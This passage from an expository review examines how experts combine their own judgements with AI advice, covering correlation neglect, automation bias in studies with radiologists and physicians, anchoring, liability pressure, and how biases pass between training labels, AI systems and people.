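| 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.184 |
| 0.7 | 0.191 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.224 |

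The second column applies when she has only two numbers to combine, her own overall estimate and the AI's. If she knew which of her clues the AI had used, she could subtract it, as Enke and Zimmermann's participants could subtract A's guess. At an overlap of 0.5, her error would then fall to 1/6, or 0.167.

She breaks even when her error with the AI equals her error without it:

(7 + 4 × overlap) / 49 = 0.200, so overlap = 0.7

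Below 0.7 the AI helps her, even though it is less accurate than she is. Above 0.7 it harms her. For other precisions, the break-even point is

½ + AI's precision / (2 × (prior precision + expert's precision))

which here is ½ + 2/10. A very weak AI therefore does harm as soon as the expert already has more than half of its evidence, while a stronger one can overlap more with her and still help.

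### As the AI improves

If the AI's precision rises to 12 and the doctor's stays the same, T is 17 and the AI alone has an error of 1/13, or 0.077. At an overlap of 0.2, the doctor with the AI has an error of (17 + 4.8) / 289 = 0.075. This is complementarity, because her error is lower than both the AI's and her own unassisted error of 0.200. At an overlap of one third, the AI's 12 clues include all four of hers, so she has nothing to add. Her error with the AI is (17 + 8) / 289 = 0.087. The AI still helps her a great deal, but she would do better to copy its answer.

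The arrangement with the lowest error depends on both the overlap and how good the AI is. The table applies the formulas of Amin and colleagues to this doctor, whose own precision is 4.

| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | AI's precision up to 12.9 | Above 12.9 |
| 0.5 | Never | Up to 6.2 | Above 6.2 |
| 0.7 | Below 2 | 2 to 4.8 | Above 4.8 |
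| 0.95 | Below 4 | Never | Above 4 |

Improving a weak AI can make the expert who uses it less accurate. At complete overlap, the doctor's error rises from 0.222 to 0.224 when the AI's precision rises from 1 to 2, because she has more evidence to count twice. When overlap exceeds 0.9, combining the doctor and the AI is never the best option, whatever the AI's precision. The hospital should keep the AI's output from her until the AI is better than she is, and then use the AI alone.

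In every row, the AI alone does best once it is precise enough. If the overlap stays the same as the AI gains clues, the AI has more of the doctor's clues too. At an overlap of 0.2, an AI with a precision of 12 has clues worth 2.4 of the doctor's precision of 4, and an AI with a precision of 20 has all of her clues. The evidence that only she has keeps shrinking, but she still weights all her evidence as if the AI had none of it. Eventually the double counting adds more error than her remaining evidence removes.

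An expert who correctly combined their own judgement with the AI's prediction would never do worse than the AI alone, so Amin and colleagues argue that better use of AI would extend the range in which experts add something. In this example, the gain is small by the time the AI outperforms a doctor who double counts. With an AI precision of 15 and an overlap of 0.2, the error is 0.0625 for the AI alone, 0.0650 for a doctor who double counts, and 0.0614 for a doctor who combines perfectly, which is less than 2% better than the AI.

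If the doctor has private information, the AI alone may never outperform the assisted doctor. Suppose ten clues are available to the AI, including only two of the doctor's four because the other two come from examining the patient. The overlap is again 0.2, but the AI's precision can't exceed 10, short of the 12.9 it would need to beat the assisted doctor. Amin and colleagues' claim that AI-only decisions are inevitable as AI improves therefore holds only if the AI can get enough of the relevant evidence, including most of what the expert knows.

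### Yes-or-no decisions and partial trust

The error formula assumes that clues follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the truth, so the best estimate is a weighted average. This is reasonable when the evidence consists of many small clues, but it fits poorly when a single fact settles the matter, like the professor's broken leg.

Many experts also have to choose between two answers rather than state a number. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to such choices by applying the normal distribution to evidence in log-odds. When the two answers are equally likely, the same pattern appears of harm, complementarity and the AI doing best alone. When one answer is much rarer, as with most diseases, the conditions under which the expert or the AI should work alone are at least as broad. The equal-odds version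 can therefore make teamwork look better than it would be in a screening clinic.

Kong and colleagues also let the expert give the AI less weight than it deserves, as most people in the experiments do. This helps protect an expert who double counts from a weak AI. An expert who gives the AI full weight can be harmed by a weak one once the overlap exceeds 0.5, but one who gives it half weight is safe up to 0.75. Underweighting is a disadvantage when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone overtakes the full-weight expert when its evidence is 1.62 times as informative as hers, and the half-weight expert when it is only 1.41 times as informative. Persuading experts to trust an AI more can therefore make their judgements worse if the AI is weak and they still double count.

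They tested the model on ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning alone and said how confident they were. The workers then talked to one of two AI models from 2024 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, although they gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight that Bayes' rule would justify. The weaker AI, Llama-3.1-8b, got 78.7% alone and 79.5% with workers, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o got 88.4% alone and 85.1% with workers, so the team was already less accurate than the AI alone.

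Correlation neglect explains little of that shortfall. The researchers estimated that only 7% of GPT-4o's evidence overlapped with the workers', and the assumption that workers completely ignored this overlap fitted the data badly. The overlap was too small for the data to show how much the workers allowed for it. Most of the loss came from workers rejecting good advice. A simulated rule that used only the worker's confidence and the AI's record on each question followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the AI's argument and sometimes see that it was bad.

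The 0.285 is less precise than it looks. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the AI answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but each worker saw only one conversation and could not know that rate. The workers were also not experts. A radiologist and an image classifier that read the same scan probably share much more than 7% of their evidence, and the model has not been tested on professionals.

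### Whether overlap stays fixed and experts learn

Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a property of the field of work, so it can stay the same while the AI improves. They argue that an AI gains clues more or less at random from those available to it. If the expert has 30 of every 100 such clues, she will already have about 30% of the AI's clues, however many it collects. They accept that overlap would change if the AI gained a new source of data, such as a sensor, or if experts began to attend to different things.

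The ChatBench estimates partly support this. Overlap varied by field, at about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. But it was also higher for Llama (0.127) than for GPT-4o (0.071) on the same kinds of question. If stronger models tend to overlap less with people, experts will remain useful for longer than the fixed-overlap model predicts. In the doctor's case, a fall in overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 would double the precision at which the AI alone becomes best.

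The model's expert also never learns. This is more realistic than it sounds, because ordinary feedback does little to teach people not to double count. In the round with 10 items, the double-counted answer of 9.88 was closer to the truth than the correct estimate of 7.75, so a participant who double counted and was then told the truth would have felt vindicated. Enke and Zimmermann also had people trade assets on overlapping information, and told them the true value and their profits after every round. The traders learned little, and prices were too high or too low in the direction expected from double counting.

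Researchers also have trouble detecting this mistake. Kovach and colleagues point out that, unless we assume people treat the AI as independent, some belief about the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's can justify almost any revision of an estimate. The exception is an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence should change. Revisions alone therefore cannot prove correlation neglect, and researchers also have to know or estimate the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann knew it from the design of their study, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated it by comparing radiologists' unassisted readings with the AI's predictions.

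The participants who switched between separate and overlapping messages did much better, so people can learn to allow for overlap when something draws their attention to it. A radiologist who sees "60%" beside a scan gets no such prompt, and she can't tell whether the AI's estimate is based on something she missed or on the shadow she was already worried about.

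## Accepting wrong advice from an AI

An AI can make a doctor too sure of her answer by repeating what she already knows, and wrong advice from an AI can lead her to give up a correct answer. Researchers usually study the effect of wrong advice by mixing deliberately wrong suggestions with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones experts accept. Experts accept many of them, and many papers call this automation bias. But automation bias means giving an AI's output more weight than it merits, and a person who weighs generally good advice correctly will still sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

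### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

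| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figure of 45.5% is rough, since RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the most experienced group had only five members. (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal.)

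The gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the harm and probably overstates it. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone. Experiments that include an unaided judgement find smaller losses. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants scored 0.357 without advice, 0.299 with wrong advice and 0.384 with right advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI output. Right output raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13 to 17 percentage points, and wrong output lowered it by 24.

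### Physicians with a language model

A language model can justify a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

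Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. The group given the errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had sound advice on the three unaltered cases. If they did equally well on those, the difference on the three altered cases must have been about 28 points.

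*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another trial with planted errors, in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1. The trial mainly tested warnings, which raised scores by 7.6 points. Neither trial had a group that worked without a language model, so neither can show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of its output did not remove the effect.

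### What a sensible doctor would do

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions about her patients. Half of the cases are clear to her, and she gets 95% of those right. The other half are unclear, and she gets 55% of those right, which makes 75% overall. An AI is right on 85% of both kinds, and its errors are independent of hers. When they disagree, one of them must be right. On a clear case, the chance that it is the AI is

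(0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) ≈ 23%

and on an unclear case it is

(0.85 × 0.45) / (0.85 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.55) ≈ 82%

She should therefore keep her own answer on clear cases and adopt the AI's on unclear ones.

| What the doctor does | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Adopts its answer on unclear cases only | 97.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
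| Always adopts its answer | 100% | 0% | 85% |

Even a doctor who makes the best possible use of the AI loses 27.5 points when it is wrong. In a planted-error experiment, she would show a 50-point gap between right and wrong advice, wider than that of the very experienced radiologists. The inexperienced radiologists' gap was 60 points, but a doctor who used the AI equally well and found more of the cases unclear would show the same gap. The gap alone therefore cannot prove that anyone gave the AI too much weight.

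The share of planted errors matters as well. If experimenters made half of the AI's answers wrong, as in the trials with three altered cases out of six, a doctor who still expected 85% accuracy would score 72.5% and would seem better off without the AI. The mammography experiment had a similar problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the first ten suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. By a standard Bayesian rule, someone who had no prior idea of an AI's accuracy and saw it get ten out of ten should put the chance that its next answer is right at 11/12, or 92%, but the AI was right on only 70% of the next 40.

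A study can show that experts give AI advice too much weight only if it compares what they gain from good advice with what they lose from bad advice, at an error rate they had reason to expect. Experiments that keep a real system's own errors come closer to making this comparison.

### Errors that nobody planted

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw the response of a language model that cites medical texts and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

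In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the system was right. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of these. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 64.6% of these and accepted the wrong advice in the other 35.4%.

The citations strongly affected whether physicians accepted wrong answers from the system. Physicians judged for each answer whether the cited sources supported it. They kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases when the system's wrong answer seemed supported, and in 23 of 25 when it did not. Chanda and colleagues rightly see this as a safety risk, but switching to the system's answer was usually correct. When the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right, the system was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the citations seemed supportive.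 It was also right in 50 of the 75 cases where they did not, but physicians adopted only 17 of those 50 correct answers. Copying the system every time would have given 87.5% accuracy, so as a group the physicians relied on it too little, even though bad citations misled some of them.

These data also show how much the rate of automation bias depends on the denominator. Many researchers count "negative consultations", a measure Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, in which a person abandons a correct judgement for an AI's wrong one. There were 17, which is 2% of all decisions but 35% of those in which one could happen. A hospital can use the first figure to estimate how often the problem will affect patients, but that figure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The second is closer to measuring the physicians' behaviour.

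In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its errors. In the mammography experiment, 24% of all suggestions were wrong, and physicians who received altered ChatGPT advice were given errors in half of their cases. The mammography and ChatGPT results therefore provide little evidence about how many patients an accurate system would harm.

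Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a higher rate with a weaker AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true percentage.

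In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the cutoff. In 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. Following the AI in these cases was therefore right only 43% of the time, which looks like overweighting. The average error nevertheless fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when experts had no time limit. The AI did not necessarily cause all 38 reversals. Pathologists often disagree with one another on this task, and an expert who estimates the same image twice may land on different sides of the cutoff by chance. The experiment had no second round without the AI to measure how often this happens.

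### How experts can underweight an AI and still follow its errors

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, if we take their stated probabilities at face value. This seems hard to reconcile with radiologists usually adopting wrong BI-RADS categories suggested by an AI.

The two kinds of study reach different results partly because they measure different things. A weight is an average over all cases, including the many in which the AI is right and the expert should have moved further towards its answer, whereas a planted-error experiment measures only cases in which any movement towards the AI is a mistake. The same people can reject much good advice and accept much bad advice, as Chanda's physicians did. They relied on the AI too little on average, and they also had trouble telling which answers to trust.

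Experts can also accept wrong advice from a confident AI when they give its advice too little weight. A radiologist who thinks a finding is 20% likely will order a follow-up if the AI provides twenty-to-one evidence for it, even if she gives that evidence only a quarter of its proper weight. If the patient is healthy, she has accepted wrong advice.

The form of the advice may matter too. Radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities, while those in Dratsch's saw a category with no indication of how sure the system was. In Kovach and colleagues' age-guessing experiment, people who received only a verdict usually kept their estimate but changed it a lot when the verdict contradicted a view they were confident in.

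### Anchoring on the suggestion

Several mechanisms could make an expert accept too much advice. One is anchoring on the AI's answer. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related regression and found a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. They interpreted the 0.44 as anchoring, but we should expect a positive weight from anyone who uses advice, and the right weight would be 0.5 if the two estimates were independent and equally accurate.

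Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad, though some of the difference would appear even if they couldn't. The AI is most likely to be closer when the expert's first estimate was unusually poor, and a second attempt at the same image would then tend to be better even without help.

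Experimenters could isolate anchoring by showing the AI's answer to some experts before they form a view and to others afterwards, or by showing experts a number that everybody knows is worthless, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel of fortune. None of the planted-error experiments on doctors described here did either. Chanda's design does rule out one version of anchoring, in which physicians start from the AI's answer. The 17 who abandoned a correct answer had committed to it before they saw the AI's.

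The effect may also have little to do with machines. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, published as *Do as AI say*, in which physicians received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate, whichever label it had. The experiment used only eight cases, and most of its physicians were fairly inexperienced.

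### Looking only where the AI points

An expert who believes an AI may also collect evidence that can only confirm its advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested for this in two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited 223 physicians online and gave each one 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered.

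The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label, so the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero.

| | Label | Patients treated | Physicians' rating of effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
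| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug mostly to patients they expected it to help, so they seldom saw how such patients did without it. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. In both experiments, the ratings for this group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have based their ratings on those recoveries without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients.

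It may have been reasonable for the physicians to believe the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the difference between two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so equal rates could not rule out the 18-point difference that the physicians reported. They also had no reason to suspect the AI, and Vinas and colleagues accept that following it may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease.

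The same defence doesn't work for the drug that had no effect. The average physician in the second experiment could compare about 34 treated patients with 26 untreated ones, and the margin of error on that comparison is about 23 points, well below the ratings of 68 and 47.

### Effort and time pressure

An expert may accept an AI's answer to avoid the work of checking it. If so, people should accept answers more often when checking is harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that finds this. Saving effort would also explain errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which wrong prompts from a computer aid made readers miss cancers that they had caught without the aid.

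Reading times give mixed evidence on whether radiologists accept wrong advice to save effort. Dratsch's radiologists took less time per mammogram as the experiment went on, but practice could explain that. Agarwal's radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI than without it, so they at least were not using it to save effort. A proper test would keep the advice the same and vary how hard it is to check.

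Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure by having experts judge half of the images with a ten-second countdown. Under the countdown, the weight the experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The countdown did not produce more negative consultations, with 19 among 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though 19 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

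Experts can reasonably rely more on the AI when hurried, because time pressure makes them less accurate. The countdown raised their average error without the AI from 13.6 to 15.3 points. It also raised the AI's share of the total weight from 42% to 49%. The share should have risen to about 48%, assuming that the experts' weights were right without the countdown and that each estimate should be weighted by the inverse of its squared error.

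### Experience and confidence

More experienced experts generally follow an AI less. In Rosbach's data, reliance, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each higher band of experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). Perfect Bayesians would also rely on an AI less as they gained experience, because people who know more have less to gain from advice.

Rejecting AI advice more often improves decisions only if the expert is right to reject it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists with the rank of professor accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. When the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

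Strong experts also have more correct answers that wrong advice can overturn. Roy and colleagues cite Povyakalo and colleagues' study of a computer aid for reading mammograms. The aid raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest.

Confidence before seeing the advice protects people slightly. Rosbach's experts relied less on the AI for images they had felt sure about two weeks earlier. People's confidence after seeing the advice is a poor guide to whether they have made an error, because agreeing with an AI is reassuring. The experts who felt surest with the AI's help were those whose answers had moved closest to the AI's. The general practitioners' confidence rose by 5.7 points after they saw wrong output, even as their diagnoses got worse. A hospital that asked doctors to flag cases they felt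 unsure about would miss many of these errors.

### Fear of a lawsuit

A doctor may also follow an AI that she does not believe to avoid being sued, a risk that participants in an experiment do not face when they disagree with it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it.

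In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, where doctors order scans and follow-ups to protect themselves. That month, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

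The jurors were not unreasonable, since the radiologist was wrong and the AI right in every version where they disagreed. But a radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm never appears in court, so the law punishes some overrides without rewarding any. Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

An AI's flag can change a radiologist's decision by lowering her threshold for acting. The typical radiologist in Agarwal's study treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, and so ordered a follow-up when the probability of an abnormality exceeded 33%. Suppose that once an AI has flagged a scan, the risk of a lawsuit makes a miss three times as bad. Her threshold falls to 25%. If she has taken the flag into account and still puts the chance of a bleed at 30%, she will order the follow-up. Anyone who saw only her decision would conclude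 that the AI had persuaded her. Researchers who want to know what experts believe therefore need to ask for probabilities as well as decisions.

This pressure is weaker when a radiologist sees something that the AI has missed. Staying silent then gives little legal cover, because half of the jurors blamed the radiologist even when the AI had made the same mistake. Verdicts also depended on when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already in view, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it alone and then again with the AI.

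## How biases pass between experts, training data and AI

Researchers who study wrong AI advice usually introduce the errors themselves. In real systems, many errors come from the training data, much of which consists of earlier human judgements. A bias can therefore start with one group of experts, enter an AI through the labels they gave its training cases, and reach other experts as advice.

### Decisions and outcomes as training data

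A system trained to predict experts' judgements loses much of the experts' noise, as Goldberg's models of psychologists did, but keeps any bias the experts share. Other records of human decisions can also pass on bias. American hospitals picked patients for extra care using an algorithm trained to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who reported this in 2019, calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

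*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* compares this case with one in which researchers used machine learning to reduce a disparity. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists have graded as equally severe. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologists' grades. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on X-rays from 2,877 people and validated it on X-rays from 1,295 others. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently showed signs of painful damage that the grades left out.

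Training a model on outcomes avoids experts' errors only if experts' decisions did not shape those outcomes. Medical costs, for example, depend on who received treatment. Among defendants released on bail, a missed court date is fairly free of such influence, but a new arrest also depends on where the police patrol.

### Labels that an AI helped to make

The choice of labels also affects how useful an AI appears. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, November 2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, once with an AI and once without, 28 days apart. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the researchers had trained the AI on that collection's grades. With the AI's help, the students' accuracy against those same grades rose from 60.4% to 65.3%.

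A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the original grades or the AI's output. They could not classify 23 of the 50 as clearly healthy or clearly diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy was 78.4% without the AI's help and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the original gain came from the 23 unclear images, where the AI had steered students towards the collection's grade.

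The new panel's grades may not be closer to the truth, because its members often disagreed about the exact grade. The AI also showed no special tendency to agree with the collection's labels on the images where the panel disagreed with them. Baltay and colleagues showed that questionable reference labels can make an AI look more accurate, but they did not show that errors in the labels had passed into the AI or that the AI's help had corrupted any labels.

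Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether an AI's suggestions change the labels people choose. They paid 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community discussions with themes such as "mistrust" or "family and friends". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without AI suggestions, the majority agreed with 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had produced. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, the majority agreed with 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them.

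| Labels treated as the truth | GPT-4's score | Llama 3.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people alone | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Made by people who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's tags that are right with the share of the right tags it finds. Neither model had changed between the two rows. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19. A majority vote could not remove the effect, because all five workers had seen the same suggestions. Some of GPT-4's tags may have been better than the workers' own, but there is no outcome to check them against. The workers were also not experts. Still, a developer who trained a new model on such labels would be training it partly on the old model's output.

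### Errors that outlast the AI

People can also carry an AI's bias into work they do without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, taught participants to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. More dark cells than light ones meant illness for half of the participants and health for the rest. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but was always wrong on those with 40% dark cells, which participants could easily classify on their own.

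In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples the AI had labelled wrongly, compared with 0.7 for those working alone (a difference of 0.59 standard deviations). Two online experiments with about 200 people each added a second phase. The table gives the error rates on the same kind of sample.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
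|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

Practising alone before working with the AI did not protect participants from adopting its bias, although 81% of those in the third experiment noticed that it made mistakes. Participants also showed the bias on samples that the AI had never labelled. Given five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had just worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet seen it, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations.

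Participants may have learned a slightly different rule from the AI, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts. They also used people who had learned the task minutes earlier, whereas a pathologist has years of other cases to draw on. A little evidence comes from clinicians. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues reporting that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions.

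### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as sad. The same network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

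To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the network on labels with the same small bias but different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Labels' excess of "sad" | Network's excess of "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
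| Random, with 53% "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last row is the simplest to explain. If the faces give no clue to the label and 53% of labels are "sad", a system that must give one answer matches the labels most often by always choosing "sad". The same thing happens in doubtful cases when the labels are partly informative. Noise cancels when a formula averages numerical estimates, but it can magnify a bias when a system must choose between two answers. A system that reported a probability could instead give 53% for "sad".

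New participants then did the task with the network. They answered before seeing its answer and could change their minds afterwards. Before working with it, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. While working with it, they called an average of 56.3% sad in their initial answers (an increase of 0.84 standard deviations), rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. No drift appeared when other participants replaced the network at both stages. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with a person.

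The network's consistency and its reputation both affected how far participants drifted. Participants who believed its answers came from a person drifted less, to 55.3%. Participants who saw human answers labelled "AI" also drifted, to 54.6%.

In another experiment, an accurate AI improved the judgement of participants, 120 of whom estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points (0.32 standard deviations). With an algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations). In follow-up experiments with more practice, the accurate algorithm cut errors by 3.6 points and the biased one increased bias by 5.0 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced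 them more, although the two effects were about equally large.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors become much larger. Their data support only one cycle of this, because they did not train another network on the answers of the people who had become more biased. Those people ended up less biased than the network, at 61% against 65%. Whether the bias would keep growing depends on the next system's training data, and training on correct answers would stop it.

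### Base-rate neglect and unbalanced training data

Two biases can also push a decision the same way. An AI's probability depends partly on how common each disease was in its training data. Suppose a patient's symptoms are twice as likely with dengue fever as without it, and 1% of a clinic's patients have dengue. The probability that this patient has dengue is then about 2%. If 90% of the training cases had dengue, the AI starts from odds of 9 to 1, doubles them and reports about 95%. A doctor who remembers that dengue is rare will doubt this output, but one who neglects the base rate starts from even odds, estimates 67% on her own, and takes the AI's 95% as confirmation.

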